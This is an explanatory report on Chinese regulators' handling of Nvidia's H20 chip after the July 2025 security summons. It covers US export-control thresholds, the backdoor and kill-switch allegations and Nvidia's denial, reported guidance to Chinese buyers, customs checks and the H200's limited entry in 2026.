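# Chinese regulators and Nvidia's H20 chip since the July 2025 security summons

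## The H20 chip and its return to sale in July 2025

The H20 is a data-centre AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for customers in China. Its performance is within the limits that the United States set on chip exports in October 2023. The US government nevertheless stopped sales in April 2025, then said in July that they could resume. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways to reach or control a chip without its owner's consent. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. News organisations then reported that Chinese officials were telling companies to avoid the H20 and that customs officers were checking chip imports. Nvidia went on to sell very few H20s.

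### What the chip does and what the US rule measures

Most of the work in a large AI model is multiplying long tables of numbers and summing the results, trillions of times a second. A data-centre AI chip does this with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel beside a store of very fast memory. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, using a huge body of data, and then to run the finished model for users (inference). Training speed usually depends on how fast the chip calculates, while inference speed usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch numbers from its memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

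The US limits applied to how fast chips could calculate. The first version, from October 2022, also capped how fast chips could exchange data with each other, and Nvidia responded with legal chips for China that calculated fast but communicated more slowly. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the US government decided such chips could still train nearly comparable models, and a year after the first version it dropped the communication test and rewrote the rest. Nvidia made the H20 in response to the rewritten rule.

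The new measure, "total processing performance", comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Datasheet speeds already include it, so the score is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at 296 trillion, so the score is the same. A chip needs a full export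 licence for China if it scores 4,800 or more, which is about twice the H20's score.

This makes the H20 look further from the limit than it was. The rule has a second test, "performance density", which is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. Data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 2,400 need some form of licence if their density is 3.2 or more. Once the score reaches 2,400, that threshold drops to 1.6. With a score of 2,368, the H20 could therefore be exported to China without a licence if its silicon covered more than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2). At 2,400 it would have needed more than 1,500. The limit that mattered to Nvidia's engineers was 2,400, and the H20 scored 32 points below it, which is hard to put down to chance. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs (Correct)* (2025) describes the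 H20 as "explicitly designed to comply" with the earlier curbs.

### Why a slow chip was still worth buying

Neither test covered memory, so Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic speed to a fraction of that of the H100, its leading chip of the same generation, and still give the H20 more and faster memory. The H100 figures below come from Nvidia's datasheet. The table halves the datasheet speeds because they assume a shortcut that skips zeros, which the export rule does not count.

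| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 148 | about 990 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |

As a rough calculation, suppose a language model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight from memory. This takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds at 4.0 terabytes per second, and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic for each token is about 140 billion operations, which take the H20 half a millisecond. Because reading the weights takes so much longer than the arithmetic, the H20's slower arithmetic units barely affect its speed, and it produces about 19% more tokens per second than the H100, which has more than six times its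 processing power.

That is very close to the advantage that critics of the exports had been quoting. IFP, in an earlier call to block the H20, put it at 20% for inference in general. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* is more specific, giving 20% more tokens per second at peak and a 25% shorter delay between tokens when the chip handles few requests at once. An operator with many users can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, but the arithmetic grows with every request added. On the figures above, the H20 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading the weights at around 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 becomes faster soon after that. This calculation leaves out the memory traffic for each user's own conversation, which would shift the balance back towards the H20. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for some kinds of inference, which was enough for a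 Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100.

The American debate over the H20 concerned the value of inference and who else could supply it. IFP argued that developers now use inference heavily during training, so a chip specialised in running models also helps to build them. It wanted the Commerce Department to block the H20 and encourage chipmakers to adopt geolocation for exported chips, an idea that reappeared in the Chinese allegation of 31 July. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that export controls push China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out. Much depends on whether Chinese factories could replace the blocked imports. In December 2025, IFP estimated their output of AI chips at 1–4% of American production that year. At that level, imported H20s would mostly add to China's computing power and displace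 few domestic chips. The estimate also suggests that China would lose significant computing power by rejecting the H20.

### Washington's decisions, April to August 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The 2023 score had left out both kinds of bandwidth. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes one group's claim that the Chinese internet company Tencent had already equipped a model-training site with H20s, and that this very probably broke the existing rules on supercomputers.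 On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

This was formally a licence requirement. Many reports called it a ban, and for four months it had the same effect, because Washington issued no H20 licences until August. Nvidia first expected to write off up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and for components it had promised to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, in the quarter that ended on 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its total revenue of $44.1 billion, and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to the results statement that TipRanks quotes.

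In mid-July 2025, Nvidia and its American rival AMD announced that Washington would let them resume sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. The licence requirement stayed in place, and US officials began to review applications only in late July. Nvidia said in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 that the US government granted the first H20 licences in August 2025. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, the company therefore had Washington's assurance that it could sell the chip but did not yet have a licence.

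In August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for the licences, and an anonymous official confirmed the terms to the Associated Press. President Trump confirmed them publicly on 11 August, according to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Trump said that Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions, NPR's Ruwitch (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*. The Associated Press headline called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a government share of export revenue closely resembles such a tax.

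In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, however, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation to require it. She said some Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. The company also warned in its stock filing that a revenue share could expose it to lawsuits.

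The arrangement seems never to have gone beyond that expectation, largely because there was so little revenue to share. By late October 2025 Nvidia had taken only about $50 million from H20 sales under the licences, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), and 15% of that is $7.5 million. The US government chose another method for the H200, which it began to license for China in February 2026. The H200 is of the same generation as the H20 but has over six times its processing power, by the Council on Foreign Relations' comparison. The H200 licences require the chips to be inspected in the United States before they go to the customer, so they enter the country as imports. Nvidia therefore owes a 25% tariff on them, which does not raise the constitutional problem that a cut of export revenue does.

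### The Chinese agencies

No single Chinese body decides whether a company may buy an Nvidia chip. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data security. It can summon a company for a formal talk (*yuetan*), which obliges the company to explain itself but is not a penalty. A cybersecurity review is a separate, more serious procedure that can end in a ban on purchases by operators of critical infrastructure.

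Other agencies handle economic policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) draws up the state's economic plans and has a say over large investment projects, including data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the electronics and telecommunications industries and promotes domestic suppliers. Both can steer companies through "window guidance", informal instructions that officials usually do not publish. Customs officers can inspect, delay or seize shipments at the border, but they do not decide which chips Chinese companies should prefer.

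Chinese regulators can also put pressure on Nvidia through technical standards. Nvidia reports that one Chinese agency has endorsed standards for new and renovated data centres that rate chips by their computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 rates poorly on the second measure because Nvidia reduced its computing performance to comply with US export rules but did not reduce its memory bandwidth. It performs about 37 operations for each byte it can fetch from memory, against nearly 300 for the H100. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling degraded chips in China to comply with US export rules. The regulator found that this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. That case is separate from the CAC's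 security claim.

### How far to trust the evidence

Outsiders know about the dispute from signed public statements, press reports citing unnamed people, and Nvidia's financial accounts. Within three months, all three had provided information about the 15% share, and the differences between them show why these sources shouldn't be ranked too simply. An unnamed official gave the correct terms before anyone confirmed them on the record. The president then said publicly that the share had been agreed, but two weeks later Nvidia's finance chief described it as an expectation. Nvidia's revenue figures later showed that little money was involved.

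A signed statement is good evidence of a position because the signer is committed to it. It can show that the CAC has raised a concern, or that Nvidia denies it, but it is much weaker evidence that either is right, since both have strong reasons to say what they say. Officials do not publish window guidance, so reports from unnamed people are often the only way to learn about it. However, readers cannot judge the informant's access or motive, and several outlets with the same story may be relying on the same person. Such reports are more credible when a named party later confirms them or when sales figures change in a way that fits them.

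Nvidia's accounts are the most reliable of the three on money. Independent accountants audit the annual figures in full and give the quarterly ones a more limited review, and the company is legally liable for misstating either. The revenue figures can show that Chinese customers bought few H20s, but not why, or whether the chip contains a backdoor. Nvidia's statement in the same filings that the Chinese government "restricted" its sales is the company's own explanation and needs the same scrutiny as any other signed statement.

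## The July 2025 summons, Nvidia's denial and the backdoor claim

### What the CAC published

The CAC's notice of 31 July is one short paragraph. In the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article written that day, it begins by stating that Nvidia's chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues". The CAC did not say what the issues were or who had exposed them. The state news agency's English report, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is milder and says the chips are "alleged" to pose serious risks. In both versions, this sentence refers to Nvidia's AI chips in general.

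The CAC then said, correctly, that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature, but it named no expert and cited no publication. Even if the technology was mature, Nvidia may not have put it into a product.

The notice mentions the H20 only at the end, where the CAC required Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting materials. The only evidence the CAC cited was an American proposal and a remark by Americans that the means to carry it out existed, and neither showed that a chip already on sale had a backdoor. Although Chinese companies had owned H20s for more than a year, the notice gave no firmware version, test result or description of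 a flaw that an engineer could check. The CAC may have held evidence that it chose not to publish.

### A summons and a cybersecurity review

The CAC cited three laws without article numbers. Geopolitechs identified the provisions that allowed a summons at the time:

- Under Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, authorities that discover significant security risks may summon the head of a "network operator".
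- Under Article 44 of the Data Security Law, they may summon "organizations or individuals" over significant risks in data processing.
- Under Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law, they may summon a company that processes personal information, or make it pay for an outside audit.

Nvidia fits this list awkwardly because it sells the chip, while its Chinese customers run the networks and process the data. The broad wording of the Data Security Law therefore suits the case best. The penalties were also trivial for a company of Nvidia's size. Regulators would first warn a supplier that left a security flaw unrepaired and order it to fix the flaw. If it refused, or if harm followed, they could fine it up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), which is about what Nvidia's H20 sales brought in every two minutes in the quarter to April 2025.

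A cybersecurity review was the greater danger. A review can start only if an agency in the review system, such as the NDRC or the Ministry of State Security, judges that a product may affect national security and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission approves. The CAC announced a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying its products, and some removed Micron chips they already had. Companies not covered by the ruling also became wary, and Micron's revenue in China suffered.

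The CAC did not mention a review in Nvidia's case. The policy analyst George Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that a summons can also end quietly, as one involving Walmart did in March 2025. The CAC set no public deadline for Nvidia's answer, and none of the three articles obliges it to publish a result. A regulator that says nothing after a summons may have accepted the company's explanation, rejected it or lost interest, so silence would not be evidence for or against the H20. When Reuters reported a new state-media attack on the chip ten days after the summons, it could cite the summons and Nvidia's denial but no finding.

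### The American sources of the claim

The remark about "mature" technology probably comes from an interview in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts told Reuters they agreed. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them.

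Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. Reuters reported that this would be technically harder than checking location, and Foster described it as a matter for discussion with chipmakers: "How would you actually implement this?" If this interview was the CAC's source, the regulator applied a judgement about tracking to shutdown as well.

Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to the bill tracker in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Geopolitechs incorrectly gives March. The bill would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export, and made companies report diversion or tampering, according to the summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). It had not moved in Congress by the day of the summons, according to an Associated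 Press report carried by CTV News. A revised text dated 15 July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let exporters comply without an electronic location check, through periodic inspections of the customer's site or certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released about a week before the summons, recommended that officials "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to make sure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. The word "existing" gave the CAC some support, since it implies that the White House thought chips already had such features. However, the recommendation was aimed at smuggled chips, and an H20 sold in China under an American licence would be there legally.

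The bill has since come much closer to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In its announcement, the chairman of the House's China committee presented the bill as a way to carry out the Action Plan. The Foreign Affairs Committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably detect diversion. It still accepts inspections as such a mechanism, as Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package. According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, this was the last approval the bill's backers needed, but Congress had not yet passed the package. The CAC was therefore right to take the proposal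 seriously in 2025, although a rule for future exports is not evidence about chips that Nvidia had already sold.

### Tracking, reporting, shutdown and backdoors

The public argument ran together four functions that differ in what they can do and in how much evidence there is for each.

| Function | Did US officials or lawmakers propose it by July 2025? | Is it feasible? | Did the CAC show it in the H20? |
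|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Yes | Yes, roughly to the level of a country | No |
| Usage reporting (data on a chip's workload and condition) | Not as a requirement of the bill | Yes, with software on the customer's servers | No |
| Remote shutdown | Foster wanted unlicensed chips not to start | Yes in principle, but harder | No |
| Covert backdoor | No | Yes in principle | No |

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise another device near the server could answer for it. The best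 accuracy is about 20 miles, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is usually enough to tell one country from another. The timing check does not give the server any control over the chip.

Operators of large data centres routinely collect usage data to see which chips are idle or overheating. This data can reveal more than a location check, because how hard thousands of chips are working gives some indication of what their owner is doing. Whether this is a security problem depends on who receives the data and whether the owner agreed to send it.

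A shutdown command can reach the H20 only through the server that houses it, so an operator who blocks the server's outside traffic also blocks the command. Alternatively, a chip could be designed to stop working unless it regularly receives signed permission. Readers discussed both designs in the comments on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, a post by the American security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025). Nobody vetted these readers, but their reasoning is easy to follow. A chip that needed permission would stop working in any isolated data centre, and its owner would notice. One reader replied that a designer could set the delay to several years, which would hide the function for longer but make it much less useful as a weapon.

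A covert backdoor is the hardest to rule out. A laboratory can grind down a sample chip layer by layer and look for circuits that should not be there, but a clean sample proves little about the next batch or about the firmware, the built-in software that Nvidia writes and can update. Finding a backdoor, however, would settle the matter. China has the chips and a strong interest in finding one, which makes the lack of any technical detail in the notice hard to overlook. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said he was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because of that lack of detail, according to press coverage quoted by one of Schneier's readers. Schneier passed on the accusation without judging it.

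There is a better case for concern than the one the CAC published. People close to the regulator told Chen it was worried that the United States might remotely disable Nvidia chips in the future. A buyer who relies on an American company for firmware and drivers cannot be sure what the next update will contain, and in 2025 Foster, a member of Congress, was openly planning a lock on unlicensed chips. He now intends to propose that advanced chips should need a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The risk of remote disabling is a reasonable argument for depending less on American chips of any kind, but it is not specific to the H20 and does not depend on a backdoor existing today.

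### Nvidia's denial and the argument behind it

Nvidia said in a statement to the Associated Press the same day that its chips had no backdoors offering anyone "a remote way to access or control them". This denial covers remote shutdown and most kinds of covert backdoor, but it does not mention location or usage reporting, which involve neither access nor control in the ordinary sense.

Nvidia gave a longer answer in August in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nearly all of the post is about why they should not, and much of it is addressed to Washington. Nvidia argued that safe systems have several layers of protection so that no one failure can bring them down, whereas a built-in shutdown function is a single point of failure, and anyone who gains control of it can use it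 against every chip. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device promoted by the US National Security Agency that was meant to give the government access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and users lost confidence in it.

Some people had suggested modeling the switch on the phone features that let an owner find or erase a lost handset. Nvidia replied that these are optional software that the user controls, while a hard-wired switch is a permanent flaw that the user cannot remove. It compared building in such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

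The argument is strong against a shutdown function and much weaker against location checks. An attacker who took control of a timing server might learn or falsify where chips were, but could not turn them off. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, also rejects the comparison with Clipper. It argues that Clipper was a classified programme with secret algorithms, whereas under the bill companies would run the checks themselves and tell the government only after confirming a diversion. That may reassure American customers, but it leaves Chinese customers close to their original worry, because an American company would run the checks and report to Washington.

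The post adds little to the denial as evidence about the H20. The good reasons not to build a kill switch, and the commercial damage if one were discovered, make it less likely that Nvidia built one. But the company offered no audit or test result, so a buyer who distrusted the denial had no new reason to trust the post.

Nvidia's later products tested its distinction between software that users control and controls built into the hardware. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built software that could show which country its chips were in, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software was optional for customers. It measured signal delay and used the chips' confidential-computing features, which let a chip prove its identity to a distant server. In its announcement Nvidia repeated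 that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and TechSpot reported that the software could monitor chips but not disable them.

This largely confirms what Foster and the CAC had said about tracking. Seven months after Foster's interview, Nvidia had a working location check that needed only new software. Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the bill's requirements were feasible ("yeah, of course we can do this"), though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

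Nvidia's location feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H20's, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). The finished tool, Fleet Intelligence, can monitor chips of the H20's generation but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for newer ones, according to Saturn Cloud's vendor guide, *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. An H20 owner could therefore install the tool and report usage, but it could not prove that the reports came from that chip.

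Fleet Intelligence had been optional for less than a year when Nvidia announced, on 30 November 2026, that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use it. The tool's records support audits by the US Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. In its 2025 post, Nvidia had considered software that users control and switches that they cannot remove, but not software that users can see and understand but must accept if they want the chips. The tool is open-source and cannot shut anything down, so the new rule does not contradict Nvidia's denial of backdoors. But it shows that a customer's control over such software can depend on Nvidia's terms of sale, and that those terms can change under pressure from Washington.

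### The state-media attacks

Chinese officials had begun warning about foreign chips before the summons. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security wrote on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social-media app, that foreign manufacturers might use hidden functions to switch on a device's camera or microphone, neither of which a data-centre chip has. The ministry advised people in sensitive jobs to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

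The best-known attack came on 1 August, the day after the summons, in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" Its author, Meng Fanzhe, demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, traced the text to a WeChat account run by the commentary section of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It never ran in the newspaper, but news organisations around the world attributed it to the paper, whose commentaries many readers treat as statements of the leadership's view. Meng signed off as "Your Party newspaper commentary guy" instead of using the formal title that marks an authoritative commentary. The China Media Project's director, David Bandurski, called the commentary an attack-dog tactic and thought that perhaps every outlet had missed the difference. That is a little unfair to Reuters,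 which stated in *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* that the text had appeared on the paper's social media account.

The commentary was still official in a weaker sense, since Meng helps edit the newspaper's commentary page. It shows that someone in the state media had permission to embarrass Nvidia, but not that the leadership had reached a verdict. Nvidia could also hardly meet the demand for proof, because no test can show that every chip and every future update is free of hidden functions.

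On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further and asserted that Nvidia chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. Reuters' report of the article mentions no test or document to support this. The account also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded that consumers "certainly have the option not to buy it". Those complaints had more substance than the security claim, since Nvidia had slowed the chip to satisfy the American rules. Buyers could also act on the complaints without knowing whether a backdoor existed.

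## Reported guidance to Chinese buyers and customs checks

### The August 2025 reports

While the CAC was questioning Nvidia, Chinese officials were also questioning its customers. Four news organisations reported these contacts in August 2025, all citing unnamed sources.

More than half a dozen people told Bloomberg that the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms in the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20, according to its 12 August report, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The notices were firmest about government and national-security work, but did not amount to a ban. One person said that officials asked in some of the letters why the firm bought H20s instead of local chips, and whether it had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The officials would have had less reason to ask about security problems if they already had proof of a backdoor.

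Reuters reported the same day that officials had called in Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to explain their H20 purchases. One of its sources, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, said officials feared that the material Nvidia had requested from customers for the US government's review could include sensitive information such as client data. This concern is more concrete than the backdoor claim, and it helps explain the timing, since the H20 had needed a US licence only since April 2025.

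The news site The Information reported in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips, citing three people briefed on the matter. According to The American Bazaar, the *Financial Times* (FT) first reported that MIIT wanted companies to justify their orders and that some had cut them. Later in August, the FT reported window guidance to stop new H20 orders until a national security review was over, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

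| Report | Sources | Agency | Firms | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 12 August | More than six people | Not specified | "A range of firms" | Avoid the H20, above all for government or security work |
| Reuters, 12 August | Three people | CAC and others | Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, smaller firms | Explain why you buy H20s and not domestic chips |
| The Information, August | Three people | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent; more than a dozen firms at the meeting | Suspend purchases of Nvidia chips |
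| FT, mid-August | Three people | MIIT | Alibaba, ByteDance | Justify H20 orders |
| FT, later in August | Unnamed people, one close to the regulators | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba | Stop new H20 orders until a review ends |
| FT, same report | As above | NDRC | Tech companies | Buy no Nvidia chips |

All four organisations found that officials were pressing companies to use fewer Nvidia chips. This finding is hard to doubt, even though some of their informants may be the same people. The follow-up coverage adds little support. For example, Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025) repeats the figure of more than a dozen firms but attributes the story to US media.

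Reuters' sources said officials had not ordered companies to stop buying the chips, while The Information's said they had. Both reports described the CAC's dealings with ByteDance and Tencent, so a difference between agencies cannot explain the conflict. The sources may have heard about different meetings, or the companies may have understood the same informal request differently. A data-centre operator told the FT that buying the chips was "not banned" but had become "a politically incorrect thing to do", according to Fudzilla's *China leans on Nvidia chip buyers* (2025).

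The reports conflict much less if the guidance stopped only new orders, as the FT reported. Reuters later found that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were pressing for confirmation that their existing H20 orders were being filled, according to Longport's *Chinese Regulators Question Nvidia Orders But Alibaba And ByteDance Keep Buying*. They would have been unlikely to do that if they had been told to cancel all their orders. A subsequent Reuters report, carried by LexisNexis as *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*, also said that regulators had asked firms in August to halt new orders.

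The accounts conflict less over government use. Bloomberg described officials discouraging the H20 in general and objecting more strongly to its use in sensitive work, and those positions are compatible. One of its sources said officials were in early discussions about extending the stricter guidance to other settings. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run large consumer services, so a halt on their orders would already have gone well beyond government work. Nvidia responded only to the concern about government use, saying the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure".

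The date of the halt is uncertain too. Notebookcheck, summarising the FT, puts the CAC's guidance within a week of 15 July, which would precede the public summons. The Information's account points to the end of July or early August. It is also unclear what kind of review companies were waiting for. According to DeepLearning.AI's *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, *The Wall Street Journal* also reported a review. The CAC had announced its review of Micron but mentioned none for Nvidia, so the sources may have meant an informal assessment.

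The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied the reported instructions. The CAC and MIIT did not respond to Bloomberg, and the CAC did not immediately respond to Reuters. The foreign ministry said on 12 August that it hoped the United States would help keep the global chip supply chain stable, but did not say what officials had told Chinese companies.

### The RTX Pro 6000D, the ports and state-funded data centres

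In September the pressure spread to a second chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI software. Nvidia designed it to stay below the US export limits. The FT reported on 17 September that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that week to stop testing it and cancel their orders. Later that day, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gave the same account from Bloomberg's own sources, who said several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

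Two newsrooms reported the September order against the RTX Pro 6000D, but the claim that it covered all Nvidia chips, which many readers came to believe, rests on the FT alone. The first version of the FT's article referred to "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, but the paper removed the word within hours, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In October, the FT again wrote that the order covered all Nvidia products.

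That October article, the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, cited three people who said that teams of customs officers had been strictly checking chip shipments at major ports for several weeks, in coordination with the CAC. The officers began with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure companies had stopped ordering them. Nvidia had designed both chips to comply with US rules, so the checks did not start as an anti-smuggling campaign.

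Customs officers later extended the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch high-end chips that had reached China in breach of US controls, one person told the FT. Two people said that some officials were also looking for false declarations on past imports. Customs had previously done little to stop chips as long as the importer paid the duty, and the FT had estimated that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips in three months of 2025. China was in effect helping to enforce US export controls, but it had its own reason to stop smuggling, because companies that can buy smuggled Nvidia chips have less need of Chinese ones. The FT did not report how many shipments were delayed or seized. Customs did not respond to the FT, and Nvidia declined to comment.

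In November Reuters reported a restriction much closer to a formal rule. Two people said the government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* describes a weaker requirement that data centres buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese makers.

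The rule could cover much of the market because most Chinese data centres have received some state money, but the sources did not know whether it applied nationwide and did not say which agency had issued it. The CAC and NDRC did not comment. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a record in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as "in force", but the entry is based on what was "reportedly" ordered and is not separate confirmation. One source told Reuters that a private company had suspended a state-funded project in a north-western province that was going to use Nvidia chips. The Information later reported, citing two ByteDance employees, that regulators had also barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres.

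### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump cleared the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, for sale to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then took about seven months to decide whether to let in the chip, which Chinese companies wanted more than the H20. In the first full week of January 2026, officials asked some companies to halt H200 orders while the government considered its conditions, according to a report by The Information carried by RTÉ. About two weeks later, officials told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that they could prepare orders and discuss quantities, people familiar with the matter said in Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). Bloomberg took this as a sign that formal approval was close. In May, Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said she still did not know whether China would allow any imports.

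The first real opening came in July, when The Information reported on the 8th that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reports that a source separately confirmed the plan to the *South China Morning Post*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that the quantity of chips shipped was "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

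By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, two people told the FT. Washington would have let each company buy up to 100,000. The NDRC had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that regulators told the companies they could send the other chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border.

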